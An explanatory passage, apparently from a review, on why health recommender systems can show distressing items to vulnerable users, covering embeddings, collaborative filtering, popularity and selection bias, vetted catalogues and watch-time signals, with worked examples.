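# Unsuitable Content in Health Recommender Systems: Causes, Audits and Safeguards

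## What health recommenders do and whom they can harm

A recommender system is software that scores the items in a catalogue for a particular user and shows the highest-scoring ones. Online shops use recommenders to pick products, and streaming services use them to pick films. Health recommenders pick items meant to help the user, such as treatments, recipes, exercise plans, articles about a diagnosis, paintings, and recorded stories of recovery from mental illness. Ill people also receive recommendations from systems that weren't designed for health, such as TikTok's video feed. Both kinds of system may show distressing content to people who are poorly able to cope with it.

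People who survive a long stay in intensive care often leave with anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress, which are part of post-intensive care syndrome. Looking at pictures of nature seems to lift their mood, at least for a while, and a few researchers have tried to automate the choice of pictures. The patient picks one of three calm nature paintings, and the software ranks more than 2,300 works from the National Gallery in London by their similarity to it. In *The AI-Therapist Duo* (Yilma, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an expert reviewed the resulting lists and found war imagery, violent storms and scenes of injury and death among the top 50. No patient saw those pictures, because the expert chose which works went into the sessions. The software was working as designed, since it was built only to rank paintings by similarity.

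### From one chosen picture to a ranked list

Every recommender needs a catalogue of items and some signal from the user. The signal may be a star rating, a click, the time spent on a video or, with the paintings, a single choice. A scoring rule uses that signal to give each item a score. The software then sorts the items by score and shows the top of the list.

To score how similar paintings are, a computer represents each one as an embedding, a list of numbers built so that similar items have similar lists. The individual numbers need not mean anything to a person. A neural network trained on many images produces the numbers from the picture itself. Other networks work from text. *Artful Path to Healing* (Yilma, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same idea, used one that turns a painting's written description into 384 numbers.

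The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths as vectors, so only their direction affects the score. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and those at right angles score 0.

An invented example shows how a battle gets onto a calm patient's list. Each painting has three numbers, for sky, water and human figures. A quiet lake is (0.8, 0.6, 0.0), a battle beside a river is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), and a cat asleep near its owner in a kitchen is (0.1, 0.0, 0.9). Measured against the lake, the battle scores 0.94 and the kitchen 0.09. Real embeddings are far richer, but the score still has no term for how a picture will affect the person looking at it. Both painting papers describe the score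 as ranking works by "therapeutic relevance", but the formula computes resemblance to a painting that the patient thought would help.

This is content-based filtering, which recommends items whose features resemble those of items the user chose or liked. *Health Recommender Systems* (De Croon, Van Houdt and colleagues, 2021) reviews 73 systems for people without medical training and describes both this technique and collaborative filtering, the most widely used technique in recommenders generally. Collaborative filtering can ignore an item's content. It learns from the ratings or behaviour of many users, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will agree again. A familiar example is a shop's "customers who bought this item also bought" list. One common method gives every user and every item a short list of numbers and adjusts them until, combined, they reproduce the ratings people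 left. The same numbers are then used to predict the missing ratings.

A hybrid system combines techniques. One example is the software in the NEON trials, which offered people recorded stories of recovery from mental health problems. According to the trial protocol, *Impact of receiving recorded mental health recovery narratives on quality of life*, each list of matches contains a few stories found by content and a few found through similar users, and the system logs which method produced the story that someone opened. Some health services add knowledge-based filtering, in which experts write explicit rules, such as recommending a stress management course to a student who reports exam stress.

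These techniques go wrong in different ways. Content-based filtering can confuse items that look alike but have opposite effects. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) gives the example of social media systems that associate videos promoting eating disorders with videos about recovering from them, presumably because the two share much of their vocabulary. Collaborative filtering could in principle tell them apart because it learns from people's reactions, but it needs plenty of reactions from people like the user. If an item upsets a small group but most people like it, the small group's reactions may have little effect on what is recommended. In *We don't need more apps, we need connection*, Apolinário-Hagen, Schobel and colleagues (2026) plan a wellbeing platform for university students that begins with content features and expert rules, which they consider safe and easy to explain. They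 expect this to produce repetitive suggestions, but will not add collaborative filtering until they know whether students accept it. The platform does not exist yet, so this is a design judgement rather than a finding.

### Closed catalogues and public feeds

Where a recommender runs matters at least as much as how it computes its scores. A clinical or wellbeing service draws on a closed catalogue that somebody assembled, so a professional could in principle review every item before a patient sees it. The operator also knows roughly who the users are. *The Implementation of Recommender Systems for Mental Health Recovery Narratives*, an evaluation of the NEON software, lists 739 participants with experience of psychosis in one trial and 1,023 with other mental health problems in another. All of them had joined as people with a mental health problem.

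On a public feed, by contrast, strangers constantly add items, anyone can be a user, and the operator seldom knows which users are ill. The ranking also isn't designed to help anyone recover. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit with simulated accounts, notes that TikTok's main ranking signal is watch time. People in distress use the feed anyway, some of them to look for help.

Some systems fall between open and closed catalogues. *SafeScreen* (Zhao, Gadiputi and Yuan, 2026) searches YouTube on behalf of a person with dementia and checks three to five candidate videos, one after another, until one passes, in effect building a tiny closed catalogue on request.

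Research on dedicated health recommenders is mostly clinical. *Why health recommender systems struggle to reach clinical practice* (El Miayar and Berrado, 2026) reviewed 136 journal articles from 2014 to 2025. Recommending a therapy was the most common task, at 46% of systems, while 29% helped people find information or services, and diagnosis and prevention accounted for 28% each. Many systems did several of these. Clinicians were the intended users of 38% of systems, patients of 26%, and both of another 26%. About two thirds of the systems produced a ranked list. By contrast, of the 73 systems for laypeople that De Croon and colleagues reviewed, 26 dealt with food and 24 with lifestyle, while only nine addressed a specific health condition.

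El Miayar and Berrado's review covers 136 health recommender systems, four of which concerned mental or neurological health. Of the 136, five were deployed and 120 were research prototypes. Ninety-six articles measured only technical outcomes, such as how accurately the system ranked items. Sixty-six articles gave no information on whether a human checks the recommendations, and 24 described systems with no such check. Designers of recommenders for people in distress therefore have few precedents, and most of the published systems had not been deployed where they could upset a patient.

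### What makes an item unsuitable

An item is unsuitable for a particular user if it is likely to distress or harm that user, even if it is lawful and harmless to most people.

Whether content is suitable also depends on the person. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a request for videos about hospitals. A former nurse with dementia may find them comforting, while a child recovering from surgery may find them frightening, so no single label would be right for both. The same is true of pictures. Yilma and colleagues describe an older study by Ulrich in which patients reacted so strongly to abstract art with straight-edged forms that the pictures had to be taken down immediately. The same art would not harm a gallery visitor, and the proposed explanation is that people under severe stress project their fear onto images that are open to interpretation.

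The third term in the definition is the moment. *First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) treats vulnerability as a state that moves between 0, for stability, and 1, for extreme crisis. A bleak film keeps its ordinary place in the ranking when the user's value is 0 and sinks as the value rises. A fixed profile misses such changes, since a person who enjoyed the film in March may be in no condition to watch it in June. But the method gives each film a single risk value for everybody, so it could not distinguish the nurse from the child. SafeScreen has roughly the opposite gap. Its profiles record a person's triggers, sensitivities and cognitive level in detail, but they don't track how that person is doing from day to day. A system that applied the full definition would need both kinds of information.

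The word "distress" in the definition is hard to apply because an item can be distressing and still be worth seeing, particularly with a therapist present. Art therapy sometimes helps people confront traumatic experiences, and recovery stories normally include some suffering. The definition does not settle whether such items are unsuitable, and it probably should not, since the answer depends on the person and the moment, which a general rule leaves out.

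Illegal content should be removed, whoever is watching, but removing unsuitable items would usually be a mistake because other people want them or benefit from them. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, argue that sensitive content should stay available and that users should be able to avoid it. They mention infertile women who kept seeing fertility advertisements on YouTube after trying to opt out. The advertisements were presumably legal and may have been useful to other viewers.

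Health recommenders can harm people with accurate information as well as false information. A patient diagnosed with an aggressive cancer that morning might be much better off without correct survival statistics at the top of the list. A fact-checker can find false information without knowing anything about the reader, but would have no reason to flag those statistics. Researchers have often been drawn to health recommenders as a remedy for false information. *Evaluation of health recommender systems* (Ananthakrishnan, Milne-Ives and colleagues, 2024) presents them as a way to steer people through unreliable material towards trustworthy advice, and an influential definition quoted by De Croon and colleagues limits the recommendable items to medical information that is proven or generally accepted.

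Another problem is unequal accuracy between groups, the usual subject of fairness research. A recommender may predict men's tastes better than women's, or serve speakers of one language badly. Equalising accuracy would not remove the war painting from the recommendations. It could even make matters worse on a public feed, where predicting more accurately what a person in crisis will keep watching could mean showing them more unsuitable content.

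### Who counts as vulnerable

If unsuitability depends on the person, a designer has to decide which people to plan for. Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues, in *Vulnerable by Design*, a workshop paper, contrast two ways of thinking about this. On the more familiar view, vulnerability is a trait of certain groups, such as children, people with disabilities or people whose ethnic origin exposes them to discrimination. Nyhan and colleagues find this view in European, British and American policy on AI and online platforms. They object that it overlooks people whom recommenders plainly can hurt, and their example is people with eating disorders, whom the policies do not explicitly name. (A lawyer might reply that disability covers some of them.)

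The alternative view locates the cause of vulnerability in the system. It draws on the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who holds that vulnerability is part of the human condition, not a trait of a few groups. A dieting video does most viewers no harm, but a recommender that responds to a passing interest in dieting with a long run of such videos exposes a susceptible viewer to far more of them than they would otherwise have seen. On this view, the recommender's design has made that person vulnerable.

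This is a persuasive argument about where to look, but the paper's evidence is weaker than its claim that design is the cause. One study it cites found that body dissatisfaction correlates with time spent on social comparison online. However, people who already dislike their bodies may well seek out those comparisons. To isolate the ranking's effect, a researcher has to hold the user's behaviour constant and observe what the feed shows. Even then, the result only measures what users are exposed to, not whether it harms them.

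The two views differ on whom to protect. If vulnerability is a trait, the people to protect are members of listed groups, and the practical task is to identify them through an age check, a diagnosis on file or a question at registration. Legislators can write such a rule, and a clinic can concentrate its staff on the patients it covers. But the rule misses people without a diagnosis and people whose crisis began only last week, and applying it requires collecting sensitive data. If the algorithm can make anyone vulnerable, every user deserves protection, and the practical task is to decide which signal the system learns from, how many items on one theme it shows in a row, and whether a user can make it stop. The operator does not need to know who is ill. But a limit mild enough for the whole public may be too mild for someone in crisis, and a strict one keeps material from people who are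 well and want it.

Nyhan and colleagues would keep the extra protection for recognised groups and add scrutiny of the design. Both views fit a working definition of a vulnerable user as someone whom an item may harm more than it would most users, because of illness, trauma, age or a current crisis. How much each view helps depends on the setting. The operators of a closed service mostly know which groups a patient belongs to by the time the patient enrols, but patients in the same group still differ. Zhao and colleagues stress that what calms one person may disturb another with the same diagnosis. The operator of a public feed rarely knows a user's diagnosis, so its safeguards must either apply to everyone or rely on a guess about the user's state of mind. Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues assume that other software can make this guess from the traces people leave online.

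## Choosing the catalogue and the item features

Before any patient uses a closed service, its designers choose which items go into the catalogue and which properties of those items the software compares. In the painting studies, the catalogue came from the National Gallery's collection, and general-purpose neural networks supplied the properties. Neither was made for convalescing patients, which explains much of why battles and storms ranked close to a calm landscape.

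### From likeness to rank

Once every painting has an embedding, the software can compute the cosine similarities and sort the paintings by them. Yilma and colleagues compute the similarities in advance for every pair of paintings, about 2.8 million pairs for 2,368 paintings, and store them in a square table. When a patient picks a painting, the software only has to look up its row and sort it.

The only information the software uses about a patient is which of three starting paintings they chose, so each version can produce only three different lists. Two people who pick the same lake painting get the same recommendations, even if one liked the water and the other liked the absence of people.

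In a second invented example, the software describes each painting by three numbers, one each for sea, dark tones and human figures. The patient has chosen the painting of the calm sea. The painting of the meadow has people in it and a strip of coast in the background.

| Painting | Sea | Dark tones | Figures | Similarity to the calm sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm sea | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
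| Shipwreck | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Sunny meadow | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

For the shipwreck, the numerator of the cosine formula is 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.992. The two lists have lengths of 0.990 and 1.008, and dividing the numerator by their product, 0.998, gives 0.99. The shipwreck therefore ranks first and the meadow a distant second. The drowning sailors hardly affect the result because they only raise the figures entry from 0.10 to 0.20.

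### What the networks learned to notice

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries. Whether any of them respond to danger or grief depends on the task engineers trained the network to perform.

ResNet-50, the image network in the painting studies, learned to name the objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. To use it for recommendation, engineers remove the final naming step and keep the numbers that fed into it. Those numbers carry information about colour, texture and shape, because these help to identify objects. They may also carry some information about what makes a picture frightening, but only by accident, because the training did not require the network to distinguish the mood of a ship in harbour from that of a sinking ship.

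Two other versions worked from the gallery's written descriptions. One used latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic model that treats each description as a mixture of topics and each topic as a group of words that tend to occur together. Paintings count as similar if their descriptions mix the same topics. The other used BERT, a language model that represents words in their context, to turn each description into an embedding. It then reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, clustered them and picked out the words typical of each cluster. Both methods can use only what the descriptions contain. A description may name the coast, the ship and the patron without mentioning dread, and Yilma and colleagues concede that the gallery's texts may not capture the emotional qualities of the works.

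BLIP's developers trained it on images paired with text, using three tasks: giving matching images and texts similar embeddings, judging whether an image and a text match, and writing captions. Its features capture more of an image's subject matter than ResNet-50's do. But a caption such as "ships at sea under a cloudy sky" would fit the calm picture and the wreck about equally well.

None of these four models was trained on how patients feel, and switching from one general-purpose extractor to another did not solve the problem. Experts rejected the text-based lists before any patient saw them. In the later study, the complaint about war and injury applied to the top 50 of both the ResNet and the BLIP lists.

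### Adding emotion to the features

An obvious remedy is to add a feature for emotional effect. Suppose the invented paintings get a fourth entry for threat, which is 0 for the calm sea and the meadow and 0.9 for the shipwreck. The shipwreck's similarity falls from 0.99 to 0.74, still above the meadow's 0.64. Doubling the weight on threat lowers it to 0.49, which puts the meadow ahead. In an embedding with two thousand entries, one extra number would have little effect unless it were weighted very heavily. It may be better to use the threat score as a filter that excludes every painting above some limit, however similar it is, though the filter would only be as accurate as the score.

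One way to get such scores is to extract emotions from text. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a film recommender that does this with reviews and plot summaries, then represents each film by 22 yes-or-no entries marking its five most frequent emotions. Reviews have an advantage over a gallery's catalogue because they record how people reacted.

A more direct method is to ask viewers. In *Emotion-based Image Recommendation System*, Miranda (2025) asked 163 volunteers to look at 15 images each, rate the emotions they felt, such as fear, sadness and happiness, and mark whether they liked each image. An image's emotion features were its average ratings from everyone except the person receiving the recommendation. Miranda then mixed three of each volunteer's images with 20 that the volunteer had never seen, and tested how well different features identified the liked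 ones. All the unseen images counted as disliked.

For a single recommendation, features computed from the pixels did best. With them, 16.4% of the top suggestions were images the volunteer had liked, against 11.8% with emotion features and 9.5% with written annotations. In lists of ten, emotion features led with 12.2%, followed by pixels with 10.8% and annotations with 10.3%. (The thesis's abstract gives a narrower lead for emotions, 11.9% against 11.3%.) These figures look low partly because, although volunteers liked about two thirds of their images, a typical list of ten had only two liked images to find and so could not score much above 20%.

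This is modest support for emotion features, but it concerns taste, and people can dislike a picture without being harmed by it. The volunteers were also not patients. The averaging is a more serious weakness if such features are to be used as a safeguard. In one of the thesis's examples, an image that was neutral on average made one volunteer angry. More than a hundred of the 553 images had been rated by only one person, and the software had no emotional information about those images when it made recommendations to that person.

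Collecting ratings for thousands of paintings is laborious, so other researchers try to predict the emotion. Mai, Nguyen and Takeda (2026), in *Beyond Vision-Language Models*, worked with 5,532 abstract artworks, each labelled with one of twelve dominant emotions. Their software learns which emotions go with written descriptions of each work's colour, brushwork, composition, light and line, and with the things depicted. Some of the associations are predictable, such as strong contrast and a tense composition with "alarmed", soft light and gentle brushwork with "calm", and a dark palette or a soldier with "sad".

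The best version named the right emotion for 59.1% of the works, but a program that always answered "calm" would be right for the 52% that carry that label. Screening depends on how well the software recognises the upsetting works. The usual measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the works with a given label and seldom applies the label wrongly. The best version scored 0.32 on "alarmed" and 0.25 on "sad".

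Mai and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which look at a picture and answer in words. The best of these reached 54.9% accuracy overall. One of the smallest was right on only about half the works but scored 0.46 on "alarmed", well above the most accurate model. A hospital that chose its model by overall accuracy would therefore have chosen a worse detector of alarming pictures. All the models compared were small open ones with at most eight billion parameters, so we can infer little from the results about what the largest current models could do.

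As another remedy, Yilma and colleagues suggest that curators write fuller descriptions of each painting's emotional qualities, though they admit that this would take a lot of work. In the same experiment, Mai and colleagues' method used detailed descriptions, more of visual style than of mood, and still failed to capture much of the emotion. Descriptions that state the mood outright might do better. Language models could probably draft them, as some researchers now use such models to assign risk labels.

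The networks themselves are also improving. Song (2026) argues in *ProFocus* that general-purpose embeddings, such as those from CLIP, miss the subtle cues behind emotion in art. CLIP, like BLIP, learned to connect images with text. Song's system adds hints in stages, following a theory of how people appreciate art, and outperformed earlier methods at recognising and explaining emotional responses to artworks.

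*EEmo-Logic* (2026), a dataset and method for assessing the emotions that images evoke, distinguishes direct from indirect effects. Direct effects come from what is visible, such as a posture, a facial expression or a colour scheme, while indirect effects come from the viewer's associations, knowledge and past. Software that sees only the image has a fair chance of predicting direct effects and those that come from associations most people share. Even with better networks, it will have almost no chance of predicting effects that come from a private memory.

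In dementia care, a person's reaction to an image can depend on private memories. Alarcão, Santana and colleagues (2025), in *Developing assistive technology to support reminiscence therapy*, surveyed and interviewed 713 family caregivers and 67 professionals about a therapy that uses photographs, music and other prompts to revive old memories. Among the family caregivers, 44% linked negative reactions to memories from the person's own life. One described a man who grew sad at photographs of his late wife and sister. An emotion classifier would presumably label a smiling portrait of the wife as happy, which would be right for most viewers but not for him. The team plans a prototype component that labels images as positive, neutral or negative and lets the caregiver overrule the label, but has not yet tested it with patients. The option to overrule is probably more valuable than the automatic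 label, because the caregiver knows which people in the photographs have died.

There is little evidence from patients. Miranda's review of earlier work describes I-CARE, which suggests pictures, videos and games to people with dementia and includes software that infers emotions from their facial expressions. In a pilot that 25 of 29 participants completed, its suggestions received an average rating of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 for random picks from the most popular items. The pilot had no control group, and the comparison does not show how much the emotion recognition contributed. The average could also hide a few very bad reactions. None of these projects has tested whether emotion features reduce the number of distressing pictures that patients see.

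### Vetting the catalogue first

Alternatively, a person can look at every item before it enters the catalogue. The painting researchers did this for their starting pictures. An expert in affective design chose 18 nature paintings, three experts cut them to six, and 186 former patients said which would best support their recovery. The three most popular became the starting pictures, but the software then searched a collection that nobody had screened this way.

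At ten seconds per painting, one person could have screened all 2,368 in the catalogue in under seven hours and removed the battles and deathbeds. Borderline works would have needed more time and a second opinion, but the catalogue is fixed, so it needs screening only once.

*Effects of a Digital, Person-Centered, Photo-Activity Intervention on the Social Interaction*, a randomised trial in nursing homes, used Fotoscope, a web app with 1,500 black-and-white photographs that the artist Laurence Aëgerter selected for people with dementia. Carers and residents browse the photographs by theme, so Fotoscope is not a recommender, but its collection could serve as the catalogue for one. None of the photographs comes from a resident's own life, because the designers wanted residents to talk about feelings and opinions without having to remember names and dates. Excluding personal photographs also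 keeps out pictures of a dead spouse. However, Alarcão and colleagues report that personal material triggers memories better.

The fullest account of a recommender with a vetted catalogue is *Content Recommendation Systems in Web-Based Mental Health Care* (Chaturvedi, Aylward and colleagues, 2023). It describes Ginger, an app that people in the study received through an employer or health plan. Ginger offered coaching by text message, therapy, and a library of more than 200 clinically validated "content cards". Each card was a short activity, such as a breathing exercise, meditation, video or reading, and most took two to ten minutes.

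New users answered two questions, about how they felt and which areas of life this affected. Six certified coaches had reviewed 170 of the cards and marked the answers that each card could help with. Combining their marks gave every card a score for each answer. In the paper's example, a three-minute meditation scored 0.72 for "anxious", 0.11 for "depressed", 0.02 for "grieving" and 0.20 for "social life". A user who ticked "anxious" and "depressed" got a 1 for each of those and a 0 for the others. On these four answers, the cosine similarity between the user and the meditation is 0.78.

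This is the same formula that matched the shipwreck with the calm sea, but here the numbers record professionals' judgements of whom a card would help. A high score therefore reflects a therapeutic opinion, not just resemblance. Ginger's approach needs experts to assess every new card, which is feasible for a library of 200 but not for YouTube.

Users who had exchanged more than 15 messages with a coach in a conversation within the past 60 days got recommendations by a second method. The software picked out the important messages in the conversation, then used a language model trained to recognise paraphrases to turn each message and each card's written description into an embedding. A card's score was its similarity to the message it matched best. Everyone else got cards based on their answers to the two sign-up questions, or random cards if they had answered "something else" to both.

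Chaturvedi and colleagues measured how often people finished the cards they opened, using data on 14,018 users from the summer of 2021.

| How the user came to the card | Opened | Completed | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to a coaching conversation | 2,364 | 1,108 | 46.9% |
| Match to sign-up answers | 4,067 | 1,712 | 42.1% |
| Random recommendation | 1,440 | 534 | 37.1% |
| Link from the coach in the chat | 7,313 | 2,698 | 36.9% |

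The recommendations section had an overall completion rate of 42.6%. The differences between methods are in the expected direction, but the study did not assign users to methods at random. Only people who had recently had a long exchange with a coach could receive conversation-based cards, and these people may be more likely to finish anything. The low rate for coaches' own links is another reason for caution, because the researchers suspect that users found it a nuisance to scroll back through a chat to find a link. Completion also measures engagement rather than whether a card helped. Someone might finish a card that upset them, or stop halfway through a breathing exercise because it had already worked.

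### Risks that vetting removes and risks that remain

Vetting removes the items that no patient in the group should see, and it also makes the recommender's mistakes much less harmful. In each list based on sign-up answers, Ginger replaced a third of the cards with random ones from the same categories to add variety. This would be unsafe with an unscreened gallery, where a randomly chosen seascape might show a shipwreck.

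Three coaches reviewed the top five conversation-based cards for a sample drawn from 110 coaching sessions. In sessions of 10 to 20 messages, they considered only 39% of the cards at least somewhat relevant, against 18% of random ones. In sessions of more than 40 messages, the figures were 75% and 56%. So a user with a fairly short conversation could still expect most of the suggestions to be irrelevant. The irrelevant cards are not known to have caused harm, but the study did not measure distress.

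Any screening can also fail because of a person's private associations with an item. In the later painting study, an expert had chosen every picture shown, but some participants still wrote that a painting had brought back bad memories or made them anxious. Yilma and colleagues found that such comments were rare.

The remaining risk is that harmless content reaches someone at the wrong time. Suppose someone joins Ginger because of stress at work, and their partner dies three months later. A cheerful card about building better habits would pass any review, but it could hurt that person badly that week. Their sign-up answers still describe stress at work. A new conversation with a coach would update the recommendations, but only if the person felt able to write more than 15 messages, and the app could then keep using that conversation for up to 60 days.

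The shipwreck problem can occur even in a new conversation, because a model trained on paraphrases matches text by subject matter. If a user writes that meditation makes their panic worse, the model may well rank a card offering meditation for panic first, since both texts are about meditation and panic.

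## Choosing what the system learns from users: popularity, ratings and watch time

Software that compares only text may not distinguish a meditation card that calms panic from one that makes it worse, but people who have tried both can. Learning from users' reactions is therefore an obvious way to improve a recommender. *Designing Health Recommender Systems to Promote Health Equity* describes health recommenders as suggesting what a user might like, often based on searches, likes and ratings. But most methods pool everyone's reactions, so a small group's reactions can have little effect on the recommendations.

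The simplest method is popularity ranking, which gives each item a single score, such as its average rating or number of clicks, and shows everyone the same list. Suppose a wellbeing app offers short films, and 2% of its users are vulnerable because someone close to them has just died. They give a film about a woman nursing her dying father 1.5 stars out of 5, while everyone else gives it 4.5. Its mean rating is

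0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 4.5 = 4.44

Suppose bereaved users make up 2% of a health app's raters and give a film about a deathbed 1.5 stars on average, while other users give it 4.5. A gentler film about restoring a garden gets 4.0 from everybody. If the app ranks films by mean rating, it puts the deathbed film first for all users, including the bereaved, who would be better off with the garden film. Even if every bereaved user gave the deathbed film one star, its mean would be 4.43. With the original ratings, if bereaved users make up a share p of the raters, the mean is 4.5 − 3p, which drops below 4.0 only when p exceeds one sixth. Ranking by clicks would be worse, because a bereaved user who opens the film and regrets it adds to its score.

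The usual accuracy measures would barely show the problem. One is NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which runs from 0 to 1 and which Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues use as their main accuracy metric. A common version divides the user's rating of the item in position k by log₂(k + 1), so lower positions count for less. It then adds up the results and divides the sum by the total for the best possible order. With these two films, the app's list scores 1 for most users and 0.81 for the bereaved, an average of 0.996.

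The mean hides the fact that about 2% of the deathbed film's ratings are very low, while none of the garden film's are. The operator could use the individual ratings to flag any film with a cluster of very low ones for a person to review, without knowing which users are bereaved. This requires many ratings, since a thousand ratings of the deathbed film would include about 20 very low ones but ten would most likely include none. Low ratings also do not distinguish a film that upset people from one that bored them.

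### When personalisation helps

Personalised collaborative filtering can correct the ranking. Its best-known form is matrix factorisation, the method that gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. A common version predicts user u's rating of item i as

r(u, i) = μ + b(u) + b(i) + p(u) · q(i)

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b(u) is how generously this user rates, and b(i) is how highly users in general rate this item. The last term combines the user's list with the item's list as in the top of the cosine formula. The software adjusts all these numbers to reduce the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings. A penalty on large numbers keeps it from fitting a handful of ratings too closely.

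Suppose one entry comes to represent sensitivity to stories about death, without anyone telling the software who is bereaved. For users, the entry is 1 if they are bereaved and 0 otherwise. For films, it is −3 for the deathbed film and 0 for the garden film. The other terms give the deathbed film 4.5 and the garden film 4.0. For a bereaved user, the deathbed film's prediction is 4.5 + 1 × (−3) = 1.5, so the garden film comes first. Other users still see the deathbed film first.

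But the software will learn this entry only if enough bereaved users have rated enough films about death. The number of entries is also limited, and the software uses them to model the differences between users that account for the most total error. The disagreement over the deathbed film contributes 0.02 × 0.98 × 3², or about 0.18, to the average squared error on that film. A taste that split users evenly by the same three stars would contribute 0.5 × 0.5 × 3², or 2.25. If there is room for only one of the two, the software will model the evenly split taste rather than the effect of grief.

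The software has no ratings from a new user, so it has to set that user's own numbers to zero and rank films by popularity alone. A newly bereaved person would therefore see the deathbed film first, and the software could detect the mistake only if they rated it. Even after one low rating, the penalty might hold their sensitivity at 0.1. A similar film would then have a predicted rating of 4.2 and still rank above the garden.

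Health services often have too few ratings for any of this to work well. *The Implementation of Recommender Systems for Mental Health Recovery Narratives* reports a median of three ratings per rated story in one of the NEON trials. If 2% of raters were vulnerable, three raters picked at random would include a vulnerable person only about 6% of the time.

Evidence from other fields suggests that personalisation most helps people who leave a lot of data. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a live test in which some readers of a news service got personalised recommendations and others got a list that weighted popularity heavily. The personalised lists contained fewer popular articles, and popularity bias was weaker for more active readers. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) found that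 data from very active users with unusual tastes improved recommendations for others with unusual tastes more than data from occasional users did. By analogy, a bereaved user who rates everything could improve recommendations for other bereaved users, but the system learns very little from someone who leaves after one bad film.

*Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) found that, on data from the music service Last.fm, matrix factorisation and a method based on similar users were both less accurate on average for listeners with non-mainstream tastes. Yet one subgroup of these listeners got better recommendations than mainstream listeners did, while another got the worst of all. Average results for "niche users" are therefore a poor guide to how well a system serves any particular vulnerable group.

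When data are scarce, a popularity list can be more accurate than personalised recommendations. In *Combating data scarcity in recommendation services* (2026), a list that ranked *American Beauty* first for everyone beat a personalised method by more than half a standard deviation on NDCG and on a second accuracy measure. A team choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the popularity list. The personalised method used profiles of users' learning styles, though, which may be a poor guide to taste in films, so this is a weak test of personalisation in general.

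Popularity also influences personalised models. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, define popularity bias strictly as recommending popular items more often than their popularity warrants. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (2025) attributes it to data in which a few items attract most of the activity, and to recommenders that amplify this skew. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, examined a model trained to rank items a user had chosen above items the user had not. The items' embeddings lined up along a single direction, and an item's position along it had a correlation of 0.99 with its actual popularity.

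*Unbiased Collaborative Filtering with Fair Sampling* (2025) removes this effect by making each item appear in training as a chosen item as often as an unchosen one. The paper acknowledges that popularity often goes with quality, so ignoring it entirely has a drawback. A more basic objection for vulnerable users is that reducing popularity bias shows them more obscure items, and an obscure film can be just as distressing as a popular one.

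No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested directly whether popularity bias leads a health recommender to show vulnerable patients unsuitable items. Such a test would need sensitive, hard-to-share records that link people's ratings or viewing to their health. The mechanism follows from how recommendations are calculated, and there is good evidence for it in music, film and news, but nobody knows how much distress it causes in health services.

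### Missing ratings and unseen items

People choose what to rate, so we can't assume, as we have so far, that every bereaved user will rate the film. Selection bias arises because people who leave ratings differ from those who don't. Chen and colleagues describe a survey by Marlin and others that asked people to rate randomly selected items and compared the results with ratings of items they had selected themselves. People tended to rate things they liked, and they were more likely to rate items that were particularly good or particularly bad. A strong bad reaction might therefore prompt a low rating, but a person in distress may close the app without rating the film.

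Missing ratings of this kind raise a film's average score. Suppose 1,000 people watch the deathbed film, 20 of them bereaved. Two of the bereaved viewers and 490 of the others rate it. The mean rating is 4.49, slightly higher than if everyone had rated it.

Inverse propensity weighting, a standard correction for selection bias, gives more weight to ratings from people who seldom leave them. Each bereaved user's rating would count ten times and each of the others twice, which brings the mean back to 4.44. But the operator would have to know how likely a distressed person is to leave a rating, and if none of the 20 bereaved users left one, there would be no ratings from them to weight. Even a perfect correction leaves the film in first place, because the majority's ratings keep its mean above 4.0.

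The nearest evidence on whether distressed people stop responding comes from studies that send short mood surveys to people's phones. In *Acceptability and Feasibility of a Smartphone-Based Real-Time Assessment of Suicide*, a pilot study among Black men, one participant described swiping notifications away by reflex when he was in a bad mood. Another skipped the last day because it was the anniversary of a death. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* likewise reports that stressful events affected whether students responded.

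By contrast, *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* reports that earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict missed answers among people starting outpatient psychotherapy in Germany. But we cannot know how participants felt at the prompts they missed, and even the least responsive had answered half of theirs. They had also agreed to answer surveys, whereas users of a film app have not, so the app would probably miss more of its distressed users' reactions.

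Many systems avoid ratings and learn from clicks, purchases and views. This introduces exposure bias, because users can react only to what they were shown. As Chen and colleagues explain, a missing click may mean that the user was not interested or never saw the item. A common shortcut is to treat both as a lack of interest. If the garden film sits in fortieth place and a bereaved user never scrolls that far, the training data will record the film as unwanted, and the next version of the recommender may keep it in fortieth place as a result.

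One remedy is to show some items at random and learn from how users react. Chen and colleagues note that this worsens users' experience. In a health service, showing items at random is defensible only with a vetted catalogue such as Ginger's.

### When lingering counts as interest

A recommender can reinforce its own mistakes, because engineers retrain it on users' reactions to what it has already shown them. On video feeds, they often use watch time to measure those reactions. A person who can't look away from a distressing video produces the same signal as one who is enjoying it. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* warns that a feed may therefore treat passing distress as a lasting interest.

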